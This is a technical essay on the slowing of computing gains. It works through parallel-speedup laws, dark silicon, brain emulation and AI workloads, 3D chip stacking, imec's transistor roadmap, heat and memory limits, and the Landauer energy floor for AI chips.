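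Amdahl's law is also optimistic, because it assumes that the parallel pieces all take equally long and that coordinating them takes no time. *How Amdahl's law restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers* (Végh, 2017) gives the example of a three-quarters parallel program running on three processors. Under the law's assumptions, it would run twice as fast as on one processor. With uneven pieces and some coordination time, it runs only 1.43 times as fast, as if just 45 percent of it were parallel.

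The same calculation gives an effective serial fraction for a real chip. AMD's 16-core Ryzen 9950X scores 3,385 on Geekbench with one core and 21,431 with all of them, according to Tom's Hardware. The speedup of 6.3 implies a serial fraction of about 10 percent. Some of that 10 percent reflects other causes of lost speed, since the cores share access to memory and usually run at a lower frequency when all are busy.

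### Gustafson's reply

John Gustafson answered in 1988 that people with bigger machines rarely run the same job faster. They run a bigger job in the same time. If a parallel machine spends a share $s'$ of its running time on serial work, a single processor would need $s' + (1-s')n$ times as long for the whole job, so

$$\text{scaled speedup} = s' + (1-s')n.$$

With $s'$ at 0.05, the scaled speedup is 30.45 on 32 processors and 60.85 on 64. Doubling the processors from 32 to 64 multiplies the speedup by 1.998, and the slowdown factor is 1.001.

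The two formulas are consistent, but Gustafson's defines the serial fraction as a share of running time on the parallel machine, while Amdahl's uses the share on one processor. The larger job would take one processor 60.85 hours, of which 0.05 hours are serial. With that serial fraction of less than 0.1 percent, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 60.85. The larger job has a higher speedup because the serial part stays the same size while the rest of the job grows.

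According to Végh, an early Fujitsu supercomputer with 512 processors had an effective serial fraction of about 0.5 percent, which was enough to waste 71 percent of its capacity. A machine with a million processors needs a fraction of about one in a million to use even half its capacity. Végh found that the effective fraction of the leading machines had fallen roughly exponentially for 25 years, but thought that reaching an exaFLOPS (10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second) would still require serious improvements. The American supercomputer Frontier reached it in 2022.

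These results come from HPL, a benchmark that solves a system of linear equations, and operators can choose to solve more equations on a larger machine. The serial fraction has therefore declined partly because of Gustafson's effect and partly because of better engineering. Végh also quotes a US government report in which a leading machine reached 0.3 percent of its peak speed on HPCG, a benchmark that depends more on memory and communication between processors.

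The National Research Council expected data to keep growing for most applications, but was "skeptical that most future software will avoid sequential bottlenecks". A larger job can also bring more serial work. For example, a weather model with a finer grid usually needs shorter time steps, and each step has to wait for the one before it. The larger job may also be worth little more than the smaller one, since forecasts and chess ratings improve only with the logarithm of computing power.

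Neither law applies to running many separate jobs. A company can run 64 serial programs on 64 processors. Each program takes as long as before, but the cost per job may fall as fast as the cost of processors. Larus points out that web servers have long worked this way, because requests from different visitors are mostly independent.

The serial fraction does not explain the whole slowdown, because performance gains also slowed for independent jobs. In Flamm's SPEC tests with several separate copies of a program, growth in the integer scores slowed by a factor of 2.2 between the late 1990s and 2013–2016. Most of that loss must come from the hardware.

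### The dark silicon study

In *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2013) tried to predict how much of the loss would come from power and how much from programs. Their term "dark silicon" means the part of a chip that must stay off because running the whole chip would draw too much power.

The researchers started with a four-core Intel chip from 2008 and projected five generations ahead, to 2018. They kept the area for the cores at 111 square millimetres and the power at 125 watts. In one projection, based on the industry's official roadmap, frequency rose by 31 percent per generation. In a more conservative one, based on work by Shekhar Borkar, it rose by 6 percent. They used measurements of existing processors to estimate the least power and area a core of any given speed would need.

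They then searched through about 800 chip designs. Some resembled ordinary processors, with a few fast cores and large caches, and others resembled graphics processors, with many slow cores. Some mixed large and small cores, or could switch between them. For each of 12 programs from PARSEC, a collection of highly parallel benchmarks, they picked the fastest design that stayed within the limits. The parallel share of these programs ranged from 75 to 99.99 percent.

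If performance had doubled with each generation, it would have risen 32-fold. The best designs were projected to reach an average of 7.9-fold on the roadmap's assumptions and 3.7-fold on the conservative ones, or 23 and 14 percent a year. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues call the shortfalls 24-fold and 28-fold gaps, but those numbers come from subtracting the projected speedups from 32. Dividing 32 by the speedups gives shortfalls of about 4-fold and 9-fold. The slowdown factors, measured in growth rates, are 1.7 and 2.6.

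Two further experiments each changed one limit. When every program was 99 percent parallel but power stayed at 125 watts, most sped up only about 15-fold on the roadmap's assumptions, and the limit on conservative assumptions was 6.3-fold. When the programs kept their actual parallel share and power rose to as much as 500 watts, eight of the 12 still sped up no more than tenfold. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues concluded that limited parallelism was the main cause of the shortfall, even in programs chosen for being parallel. On the roadmap's assumptions, the best chip in 2018 had 442 cores, but 35 cores gave 90 percent of its speedup.

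The model left out most of the time processors spend waiting for each other, so the researchers treated the results as upper limits. They also excluded server software, which has far more independent work.

Clock frequencies since then have been much closer to the conservative projection than to the roadmap. Starting from 3.2 gigahertz, the roadmap implied about 12 gigahertz by 2018, and the conservative projection implied about 4.3. The newest processors in the chart by Hennessy and colleagues reach about 5 gigahertz in short bursts.

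Flamm's test with several copies is again the closest comparison for performance on highly parallel work. He found growth of about 25 percent a year from 2005 to 2012, which would amount to roughly ninefold over a decade. That falls between the 6.3-fold and 15-fold gains that the study projected for programs that are 99 percent parallel. The comparison is loose because the years differ and Flamm did not hold power or chip area constant, but it does not suggest that the study was too pessimistic.

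Chip makers eventually built chips with more than a hundred cores, but they abandoned the 125-watt limit to do it. *CPU performance end 2025* (2025), a table on a personal website, lists an AMD server chip with 192 cores that draws 450 to 500 watts and an Intel one with 128 cores that draws 500. These chips suit customers with thousands of independent requests to process. Core counts have grown much less on desktop computers, where one person waits for one program.

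### Does brain emulation escape the slowdown?

Hanson expected the gains relevant to brain emulation to slow by little more than a factor of two, partly because emulation is "already nicely parallel". Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, so the argument rests on how brains work. A simulation advances in small time steps, and within each step the program can update every neuron separately, because each depends only on its own state and the signals that have already reached it. A human brain has tens of billions of neurons, which is enough work for any plausible number of processors.

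The steps themselves have to happen in order, and processors have to exchange signals between them. Suppose the calculation for one step takes $W/n$ on $n$ processors and the exchange takes a fixed time $L$. Each step then takes

$$T = \frac{W}{n} + L,$$

which is Amdahl's law with communication as the serial part.

If each step represents one millisecond in the brain and the exchange takes 10 microseconds, an emulation at ordinary human speed spends 1 percent of its time on the exchange. Running at ten times human speed takes 11 times as many processors, and running at fifty times takes 99 times as many. The emulation cannot go faster than a hundred times human speed unless communication improves. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* describes Hanson's assumption that an emulation running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power. In this example, that is nearly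 right at low speeds but greatly underestimates the computing power needed near the limit.

Efforts to make emulations cheaper or more numerous can avoid that limit, because separate emulations can run as independent jobs. Hanson's claim is therefore plausible for the cost and number of emulations, but weaker for their speed.

But parallel emulations still face the power problem. Gains from running independent copies of ordinary programs had already slowed by a factor of 2.2 relative to the late 1990s, or 1.6 relative to a two-year doubling time. If emulations ran on the same processors, that slowdown would account for most or all of Hanson's factor of two before reversible computing slowed gains further. To stay within that factor, emulations would need better-suited hardware, or the slowdown would have to be measured against a slower baseline, such as the pace in 2013.

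### AI training and inference

AI models share the main advantage of emulations, which is that many processors can work on them at once. Most of a model's work is multiplying large matrices, and different processors can calculate different parts of the result at the same time. Like emulations, AI models must also proceed in steps.

In each training step, the system processes a batch of examples and calculates how to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The next step uses the adjusted model. Processors can divide a batch among themselves, but they have to combine their adjustments before the next step. Suppose 1,000 processors need one second for the calculation and 0.05 seconds for the exchange, and the exchange takes the same time on any number of processors. With a fixed batch, going from 16,000 to 32,000 processors makes training only 1.38 times as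 fast.

Developers can instead enlarge the batch along with the machine, as Gustafson would recommend, so that each step still takes 1.05 seconds but covers more examples. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of the best adjustment, but once the estimate is accurate enough, doubling the batch no longer halves the number of steps. Developers can also train larger models, which give each processor more to do, although processors that hold different parts of one model have to exchange results in the middle of every step.

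Patterson said in 2018 that leading machine-learning researchers were increasing the computation they used for training tenfold each year. With jobs growing that fast, the serial fraction was unlikely to be the main constraint. But much of that growth came from buying more hardware, so it doesn't show how fast the hardware itself was improving.

Inference, or running a trained model, is easy to do in parallel for many users because their requests are independent, but a single answer is much harder to speed up. A typical language model can process a whole prompt in parallel, but it generates one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. At 100 tokens a second, a 10,000-token chain of reasoning takes 100 seconds, and serving more users in parallel doesn't shorten it. Splitting the calculation for each token across more chips helps until the added time for exchanging results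 exceeds the time saved on arithmetic.

Developers avoid part of this delay with a method that resembles branch prediction. A small, fast model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once and keeps the ones before the first mistake. Developers can also redesign a model so that its parts communicate less or fit the available chips better. Someone emulating a particular brain has much less freedom to do this, because the emulation has to reproduce the brain's wiring.

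## Stacked chips, memory distance and cost per transistor

Parallel processors can only work as fast as they receive data, and most of the data sits in memory on other chips. Stacking layers of circuits, or 3D integration, can bring that memory closer. It also lets manufacturers fit more transistors into the same area once they can't shrink them much further. Hanson expected stacking to cause the second of the slowdowns he predicted.

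### What manufacturers already stack

Companies already sell several kinds of 3D chip, but designs that place one logic transistor directly above another were still at the demonstration stage in 2026.

| Form | How it works | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked memory | Makers finish memory chips separately, then join them with vertical wires | In production |
| Bonded chips | Makers attach a processor to a finished layer of cache or other circuits | In production |
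| 3D flash | Makers deposit hundreds of layers, then etch through many of them at once | In production |
| Complementary transistors (CFET) | The two transistor types in a logic gate sit one above the other | Demonstrations |
| Logic grown layer on layer | Researchers make new transistors on top of finished circuits | Demonstrations |

The stacked memory in AI chips is called high-bandwidth memory. Each stack sits beside the processor on a thin piece of silicon, the interposer, which carries thousands of wires between them. One example of bonded chips is the desktop processors that AMD has sold since 2022 with an extra layer of cache. Programs run faster, without being rewritten, when more of their data is in the larger cache.

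Growing one layer of logic directly on top of another is harder, because making a good silicon transistor normally takes temperatures that would ruin the metal wiring underneath. Researchers therefore need materials or methods that work at lower temperatures.

The Belgian semiconductor research institute imec wants to extend bonding to the processor's own logic. imec's *The downside of a general-purpose technology platform* observes that the transistors that most need to be small are not the powerful ones that send signals along long wires. A manufacturer could therefore make the small transistors in one layer with its most advanced process and the powerful ones in another. According to Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), imec expects such layered processors after 2030. They depend on several unfamiliar manufacturing methods. One is supplying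 power through the back of the chip, which requires thinning the wafer and handling it with special equipment, as Semiconductor Engineering's *CMOS 2.0* explains.

### The cost of another layer

A factory makes many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The cost of a transistor depends on how many working ones it gets from each wafer:

$$\text{cost per working transistor} = \frac{\text{cost of a processed wafer}}{\text{transistors per wafer} \times \text{share of chips that work}}.$$

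Shrinking transistors fits more of them on a wafer for roughly the same processing. An Steegen of imec recalled in 2017 that each generation had once doubled the number of transistors per area "for the same cost". imec's *Linking metrology needs to the evolving logic technology roadmap* dates the end of that period to around 2005. Factories later had to print some patterns in two or more passes because their equipment could not print such fine features in one, and the extra passes made wafers more expensive.

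A commenter on Overcoming Bias objected to Hanson's post, arguing that stacking has neither of the advantages of shrinking. Smaller transistors came from the same manufacturing steps and used less energy, while a second layer needs its own steps and its transistors are no more efficient. The commenter thought this made 3D chips "nearly irrelevant" unless the manufacturing process became dramatically cheaper.

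Stacking separately made layers generally doesn't lower the cost per transistor. Two layers contain twice as many transistors as one, but the manufacturer pays for both layers and for joining them. Defects can raise the cost further. If each of four layers has a 90 percent chance of working and the manufacturer can't test them before joining them, only 0.9⁴, or 66 percent, of the stacks work. At $10 a layer, four layers cost $40, but each working stack costs about $61, or $15 a layer. If the manufacturer can test the layers and discard the bad ones, each good layer costs about $11, plus the cost of testing and of any stacks spoiled in bonding.

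A manufacturer that bonds individual chips can test them before assembly. Bonding whole wafers is quicker, but the manufacturer can't prevent a good chip on one wafer from being bonded to a bad one on the other.

A flat chip with four times the area would also have a 66 percent yield if defects were scattered at random, because a defect in any quarter would ruin it. Stacking tested chips can therefore waste less silicon than making one very large chip. This is a saving compared with other ways of using more silicon, but it doesn't repeat every two years as the saving from shrinking transistors did.

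### Why flash memory escapes the objection

Flash memory stores the data in phones and solid-state drives. Factories make 3D flash by depositing alternating layers of two materials, etching deep holes through them and lining the holes with further materials. A memory cell forms wherever a hole crosses one of the layers, so one etching step helps make cells on every level.

If the shared steps cost $F$ and depositing each layer costs $v$, the cost per layer of cells with $N$ layers is

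$$\frac{F}{N} + v.$$

Suppose the shared steps cost as much as depositing 100 layers. Going from 100 to 200 layers then lowers the cost per cell by 25 percent. The next doubling saves 17 percent, and the one after that 10 percent. The savings shrink because depositing the layers makes up more of the total cost each time.

Samsung began mass production of 24-layer 3D flash in August 2013, five months after Hanson's post. By late 2024, SK Hynix was making 321-layer flash. The number of layers had doubled about every three years, which is slower than the traditional Moore's law but much faster than the recent growth in logic density. The added layers also required no effort from programmers, since a program reads a file from 3D flash the same way as from any other drive.

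The sharing has limits. Very deep holes are difficult to etch evenly, so manufacturers build tall stacks in sections and etch each section separately. In a paper listed in VLSI Symposium's *2026 IEEE Symposium on VLSI Technology Images and Captions* (2026), Kioxia proposes bonding separate wafers of memory cells to make stacks of more than 1,000 layers. A manufacturer would then pay for every wafer in the stack, although each would contain hundreds of layers.

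The commenter's argument therefore fails for flash but remains strong for processors. Flash repeats the same simple structure on every level, so one set of holes can serve all the levels. Logic needs a different pattern of transistors and wires on each level, which the factory has to print separately.

### Complementary transistors

CFETs are an intermediate case. Logic gates use transistors in pairs, one type conducting when its input is on and the other when its input is off. Designers normally place the two side by side with a gap between them. A CFET puts one above the other, which removes the gap.

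Mujtaba estimates in *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won’t Arrive Till 2034* that CFETs would be 1.6 to 1.8 times as dense as nanosheet transistors, the design manufacturers are now introducing. Always Be Curious reports that Intel's experiments reduced the area of logic circuits by 30 to 50 percent, which corresponds to 1.4 to 2 times the density. At 1.6 times the density, CFETs would make each transistor cheaper as long as a wafer cost less than 1.6 times as much and the same share of chips worked.

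Whether that happens depends partly on how many steps the two levels can share. The factory patterns both levels in one sequence in the monolithic version, but in the sequential version it patterns them separately, repeats some critical steps and turns the wafer over twice, which distorts the wafer and makes the levels harder to align. According to imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, the monolithic version is probably the faster route to production until alignment improves.

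Neither version is close to commercial quality. In 2026, imec's engineers raised the share of working bottom transistors in their test devices from 45 to 85 percent, and the current through them rose fivefold. A commercial chip needs nearly all of its billions of transistors to work. If failures were independent, only about 20 percent of circuits with ten of these bottom transistors would work. Samsung has, however, shown that the structure can be small enough. The stacked transistors it presented at the VLSI Symposium (2026) have gates 42 nanometres apart, the spacing that imec expects for commercial products in the 2030s.

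Higher density would not make transistors faster. imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* simulates a ring of 15 simple gates, around which a signal travels faster when the transistors switch faster. Making cells smaller narrows the channels that carry current, which slows the circuit. With further reductions in stray capacitance, the simulated first CFET generation could be about as fast as the most advanced nanosheet generation now in production. Programs would then gain from the additional transistors mainly by using more of them at once, so the limits of parallel computing would apply again.

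Changing the transistor's structure also requires large investments in factory equipment. imec says that chip makers have always been reluctant to make such changes, and that they would want to use the new structure for several generations. This burden of adaptation is like the one Hanson described, but it falls more on manufacturers than on programmers.

### imec's roadmap and the price of density

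imec regularly publishes a roadmap of future manufacturing generations, or nodes. Names such as N2 (for 2 nanometres) and A7 (for 7 ångströms, or 0.7 nanometres) don't correspond to the size of anything on the chip. More useful measures are the distance between neighbouring gates and the height of a standard cell, one of the small ready-made circuits from which designers assemble a processor. Multiplying the two gives an area that is roughly proportional to the space a given circuit needs.

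The years and dimensions below come from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, except the starting year, which comes from Always Be Curious.

| Node | Year | Gate spacing (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Area (nm²) | Density gain over previous node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 6,336 | – |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5,175 | 1.22 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 4,116 | 1.26 |
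| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 3,360 | 1.23 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2,688 | 1.25 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 1,950 | 1.38 |

Density rises 3.2-fold in twelve years, a growth rate of about 0.10 a year. At that rate it would double every seven years, 3.5 times as long as under a two-year Moore's law. Gate spacing stays at 42 nanometres from A10 to A5, so all of the gain between those nodes comes from shorter cells.

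The earlier pace is uncertain. Mujtaba reports that logic density grew by 50 percent a year from 1998 to 2010 and that there has been no significant scaling in the past few years. But he also says that the area of a memory cell halved every year in the earlier period, which would mean that memory density grew by 100 percent a year. Halving every two years, the traditional pace, would mean growth of 41 percent a year. His description of the later period is hard to reconcile with Steegen's statement in 2017 that transistor numbers were still doubling. She agreed that there had been a slowdown, but said it was in what users gained from each generation.

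Transistors stop getting cheaper if wafer cost rises as much as density. Between N2 and A14, a 22 percent increase in wafer cost would cancel the saving, assuming the same share of chips worked. At constant wafer cost, the density gains in the table would reduce the cost per transistor by only 18 to 28 percent per node, compared with 50 percent when density doubled. Foundries, which make chips designed by other firms, don't publish their wafer prices, but Mujtaba says that advanced nodes are becoming more expensive because the machinery costs more. The decline in cost per transistor has therefore probably slowed more than the growth in density.

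Published accounts of the roadmap disagree about later dates. Tom's Hardware puts A7 in 2033 and A3 in 2038, while Mujtaba gives 2034 and 2040 and says his dates mark the end of development, not the start of production. imec's articles link CFETs to A7 without giving a year. In February 2026, imec expected monolithic CFETs at that node. By September, it described them as one of three options for A7, along with further nanosheet scaling and processors split into layers, though it still thought CFETs would most likely be introduced at A7.

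The dates have also moved before. An earlier roadmap had CFETs arriving in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans*. Bits&Chips reported a date of 2036 for A2, the node after A3, but Always Be Curious now puts A2 at 2041. If A3 slipped by another five years, density would take ten years to double from its 2026 level.

### The heat limit

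Stacking active layers brings back the heat problem that stopped clock frequencies from rising. If a layer measuring 10 by 10 millimetres produces 50 watts, four stacked layers produce 200 watts. The top surface, which touches the cooler, stays at 100 square millimetres. If each layer is 0.05 millimetres thick, the three extra layers add only 6 square millimetres at the sides.

Heat from the bottom layer also has to pass through all the others. Let each of $N$ layers produce heat $p$, and let $R$ be the thermal resistance between the top layer and the surroundings and $r$ the resistance between neighbouring layers. The bottom layer then becomes hotter than the surroundings by

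$$\Delta T = RNp + rp\,\frac{N(N-1)}{2}.$$

The first term grows in proportion to the number of layers, and the second grows almost with the square of that number, because the gaps near the top carry the heat of every layer below them. Going from two layers to four doubles the first term and multiplies the second by six.

Designers can avoid the extra heat by running each layer more slowly. If they lower the voltage in proportion to the frequency, power falls with the cube of the frequency. With total power held constant, $N$ layers can each run at $N^{-1/3}$ of the original frequency and together do $N^{2/3}$ times as much work. Two layers give 1.6 times the work and four give 2.5 times. Each doubling of useful performance therefore takes 1.5 doublings of the number of layers, even for a perfectly parallel program.

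This is optimistic, because designers have had little room to lower voltages since Dennard scaling failed. If the voltage can't fall at all, two layers must each run at half speed, and together they do no more work than one layer at full speed. Better cooling or logic that wastes less energy per operation, such as reversible circuits, would relax the limit.

Memory is easier to stack because most of its cells are idle at any moment, but its position still affects cooling. AMD first put its extra cache on top of the processor cores, then moved it underneath in 2024 so that the cores would be closer to the cooler. imec expects heat to become a bigger problem with CFETs too, because they concentrate more switching in the same area. It hopes that materials that conduct heat better can help.

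### Shorter wires and closer memory

Stacking doesn't make an individual transistor more efficient, but it reduces the energy a chip uses to move data between transistors. The energy needed to send a signal is proportional to the wire's capacitance, which is roughly proportional to its length. Folding a square chip into four layers halves the length of each side, so a wire from one edge to the other needs about half as much energy. The vertical connections add very little energy because the layers are thin.

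The gain can be much larger for data that would otherwise come from another chip, and waiting for such data often slows a processor. imec calls this the memory wall, meaning that memory bandwidth, the amount of data a processor can read per second, has not kept up with arithmetic speed. According to Nvidia's specifications, its V100 AI chip, released in 2017, could carry out 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second and read 0.9 trillion bytes a second from memory. The H100, released in 2022, could carry out about 990 trillion operations and read 3.35 trillion bytes. Arithmetic speed rose almost eightfold in five years while bandwidth rose less than fourfold, even though both chips used stacked memory.

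If $P$ is the peak arithmetic speed, $B$ the bandwidth and $I$ the number of operations a program carries out for each byte it reads, then

$$\text{speed} \leq \min(P,\; BI).$$

To use an H100's full arithmetic capacity, a program must perform about 295 operations for each byte it reads from memory, compared with 139 on a V100. A language model generating text for one user reads each two-byte parameter from memory, multiplies it by a number and adds the result to a total. That is two operations for two bytes, or one per byte, so the model can use only about a three-hundredth of the H100's arithmetic capacity. Doubling the memory bandwidth would double the output, but doubling the arithmetic speed would not increase it.

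Memory bandwidth can keep pace with computing speed. Nvidia's 2024 B200 carries out about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second and reads 8 trillion bytes a second from memory. That is 281 operations per byte, slightly fewer than the H100. Nvidia achieved this by using faster memory and attaching more stacks of it.

Nearby memory is small, however, and most programs need more data than it can hold. Suppose a read from nearby memory takes one unit of energy and a read from distant memory takes 100. A program that makes 90 percent of its reads from nearby memory uses an average of 10.9 units per read, 10 of which come from the distant reads. Reducing the energy of nearby reads to zero would save only 8 percent. Raising their share to 99 percent would reduce the average to about two units.

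Much of that improvement has to come from software, which is why Hanson expected another adaptation. In matrix multiplication, for example, programmers divide the matrices into square tiles that fit in nearby memory and reuse each number many times before fetching the next tile. With tiles $b$ numbers wide, each number fetched is used in about $b$ multiplications. Doubling $b$ halves the traffic to distant memory but needs four times as much nearby memory. Four layers of cache in place of one would therefore halve the traffic, and sixteen would halve it again.

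Programmers don't have to rewrite their code for each taller stack, because they can make the tile size adjustable. Processors also manage their caches automatically, and most people who multiply matrices use a library that specialists have tuned. Programs that jump unpredictably between distant pieces of data, as some searches through large networks do, are much harder to adapt. Closer memory may help these programs little until it can hold the whole dataset.

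imec expects much faster progress in bandwidth than in logic density. On its 2026 roadmap, as Always Be Curious describes it, the interposer gradually gains memory of its own. The bandwidth of this memory rises from 0.01 to 2 trillion bytes per second per square millimetre between A14 and A2. That is a 200-fold increase in about 13 years, or a doubling every 1.7 years. Memory density on the interposer rises only from 40 to 300 megabits per square millimetre between N2 and A2, doubling about every five years. These are plans for technology that nobody yet manufactures, and the bandwidth starts from a very low level.

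### A slowdown or a partial remedy

Hanson was right to expect slower gains in the period when chips became three-dimensional, but stacking seems to be more a response to the slowdown than its cause. Manufacturers are running out of ways to shrink transistors whether or not they stack them. If CFETs never worked, imec's projected density growth after A10 would be harder to achieve. A forecaster who has already allowed for the end of shrinking should therefore not subtract another slowdown for 3D chips, because stacking should recover some of the loss.

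How much stacking helps depends on the product. It has helped flash memory a lot, because shared processing steps let manufacturers add cells cheaply for more than a decade. Stacked memory and bonded cache help programs that spend much of their time waiting for data. Stacking helps much less with programs limited by arithmetic, because extra layers of logic cost almost as much as separate chips and produce heat that is hard to remove.

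Hanson's mechanism is real, but so far it has mostly affected manufacturers, who have to develop new processes and replace equipment before they can sell stacked chips. Programmers have found stacked chips much easier to adapt to than parallel computing. If processors themselves become tall stacks in which each part has fast access only to the memory directly above or below it, some programs would need the kind of redesign Hanson had in mind.

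## The energy floor for ordinary computing

Adding cores or layers produces more heat, so further gains depend on how much computing a chip can do per joule. Ordinary chips can't improve on this measure forever, because erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, called the Landauer limit, and a reliable chip has to use far more than that.

### The Landauer limit

Rolf Landauer, a researcher at IBM, derived the minimum in 1961. His argument relies on the basic laws of physics being reversible, meaning that two different states of an isolated system never turn into the same state. If a computer holds one bit and everything around the bit can be in any of $N$ states, together they have $2N$ possible states. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. The bit then has only one value, but the $2N$ starting states must lead to $2N$ different final states, so the surroundings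 must have twice as many possible states as before.

Entropy is Boltzmann's constant $k$ times the natural logarithm of the number of possible states, so doubling that number adds $k \ln 2$. Surroundings at temperature $T$ take up this entropy as heat, and the amount of heat is at least

$$E = kT \ln 2.$$

Boltzmann's constant is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, $kT$ is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and the Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

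Cooling the computer doesn't help much. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (Demaine, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) calculates that even liquid nitrogen would lower the limit by less than a factor of five. Even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy saved to move the heat back to room temperature.

Most logic gates erase information because they have more possible inputs than outputs. An AND gate outputs yes only when both of its inputs are yes, so an output of no could have come from any of three input combinations. Demaine and colleagues count the erased bits as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of possible inputs to possible outputs, which for an AND gate is $\log_2(4/2)$, or one bit. A NOT gate, which swaps yes and no, erases nothing, yet the NOT gates in today's chips still turn energy into heat every time they switch. Erasing information accounts for almost none of the energy that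 chips use today.

### Why practical chips stop far above the limit

Random thermal motion can flip a signal. If the right and wrong values of a signal differ by an energy $E$, the chance of an error each time a gate switches is roughly $e^{-E/kT}$. At the Landauer limit this formula gives an error half the time. To keep errors down to one in $M$ switches, a chip needs

$$E \geq kT \ln M.$$

Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 gigahertz. If a tenth of them switch in each clock cycle, the chip performs about 2 × 10²⁷ switches in five years. Limiting it to one expected error in that time requires 63 $kT$ per switch, and limiting 100,000 such chips to one expected error in total requires about 75 $kT$. Extra reliability takes little additional energy because the energy per switch grows only with the logarithm of $M$. In *Reversible Computing*, Frank (2004) used a round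 figure of 100 $kT$, which is 144 times the Landauer limit.

Wires use much more energy than this. When an ordinary circuit charges and discharges a wire, it turns $CV^2$ into heat, where $C$ is the wire's capacitance and $V$ the voltage. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the capacitance of wires on a chip as about 2 picofarads per centimetre. (CMOS is the standard way of building gates from pairs of opposite transistors.) At 0.7 volts, charging and discharging a wire one micrometre long therefore uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules, or 34,000 times the Landauer limit.

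Thinner wires don't solve the problem, because manufacturers also place them closer together, which keeps the capacitance per centimetre about the same. Ho and colleagues found no real change in this figure in industry reports between 2007 and 2022. Designers can save energy only by shortening the wires, lowering the voltage or sending fewer signals. Signals that leave the chip use especially large amounts of energy. According to rough figures collected by Ho and colleagues, reading one bit from separate memory takes about 5 picojoules, while a 16-bit arithmetic operation takes about 0.15. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes some 500 times as much energy as using it in one operation.

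### The record of energy efficiency

Koomey's law, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, is the observation that the number of computations per unit of energy doubles at a steady pace. He and his colleagues found that, for computers running at peak output, this number doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009. According to Electronic Design, it increased more than ten billion-fold from the mid-1940s to 2000.

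Efficiency improved more slowly at the end of the period than the long-run average suggests. Koomey (2015) reported in *Our article, “Efficiency's brief reprieve”* that efficiency at peak output had doubled only every 2.7 years since 2000, and expected that pace to last until 2020. Typical-use efficiency, which also counts idle time, was set to improve faster because idle computers were using less and less power. That helps laptops much more than AI chips, which data centres keep busy.

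The table compares these rates with two others. The last row divides the 16-bit speeds of Nvidia's V100 and B200 by their power, which Nvidia specifies as 300 and 1,000 watts.

| Machines | Period | Doubling time | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers at peak output | 1946–2009 | 1.57 years | 0.44 |
| Computers at peak output | After 2000 | 2.7 years | 0.26 |
| Record-holding supercomputers, ASCI Red to Frontier | 1997–2022 | 1.6 years | 0.43 |
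| Nvidia AI chips, V100 to B200 | 2017–2024 | 2.9 years | 0.24 |

The supercomputers seem to have escaped the slowdown, but only about half of their progress came from better transistors. Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* divides the 40,000-fold gain into two factors of about 200. One came from reducing the energy needed to switch the smallest transistor gate, which fell from about a femtojoule (10⁻¹⁵ joules) to about five attojoules (5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules), halving every 3.3 years. The other came from improvements in architecture, packaging, memory, connections and software. A floor on switching energy doesn't directly stop those improvements, but Sandia's researchers think they are limited too.

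### An estimate for AI chips

Ho and colleagues tried to estimate the highest efficiency that ordinary chips could ever reach, to within a factor of ten. They chose 4-bit operations because AI models can often work with such short numbers, and short numbers take less energy. They calculated the energy of the transistors and the energy of the wires separately, then added the two:

$$E = QN + C_L L N V^2.$$

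Here $Q$ is the energy of one transistor switch and $N$ is the number of switches in one operation. Each switch also charges a wire of length $L$, with capacitance $C_L$ per unit length, at voltage $V$.

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch, $Q$ | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Switches per operation, $N$ | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance, $C_L$ | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per centimetre |
| Wire length per switch, $L$ | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
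| Voltage, $V$ | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The number of switches is based on a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers, which needs about 300 transistors. The low estimate of 30 assumes that only a tenth of them switch. The high estimate of 3,000 assumes that they all switch and that control circuits multiply the total by ten. Ho and colleagues think a roughly tenfold overhead is realistic. Even if the H100 devoted only a third of its transistors to 16-bit arithmetic, it would have roughly 50,000 for each operation it completes in a clock cycle, about ten times the 4,800 or so that a bare 16-bit multiplier needs.

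The transistor calculation allows between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule. For the wires, the inputs in the table give 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹, a wider range than the one printed in the paper. The two ranges have almost the same midpoint on a logarithmic scale, just under 2 × 10¹⁶. Ho and colleagues left out leakage, which they estimate at about 0.01 watts for a chip the size of an H100 with modern transistors.

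They then drew random values from each range many times and calculated the total. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. This is lower than either midpoint because both transistors and wires use energy, and in most draws one of the two uses much more than it would at its midpoint. The standard deviation was 0.7 powers of ten, or a factor of five in each direction.

To compare this with the H100, Ho and colleagues assumed that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The limit is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. One standard deviation in each direction gives a range of about 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

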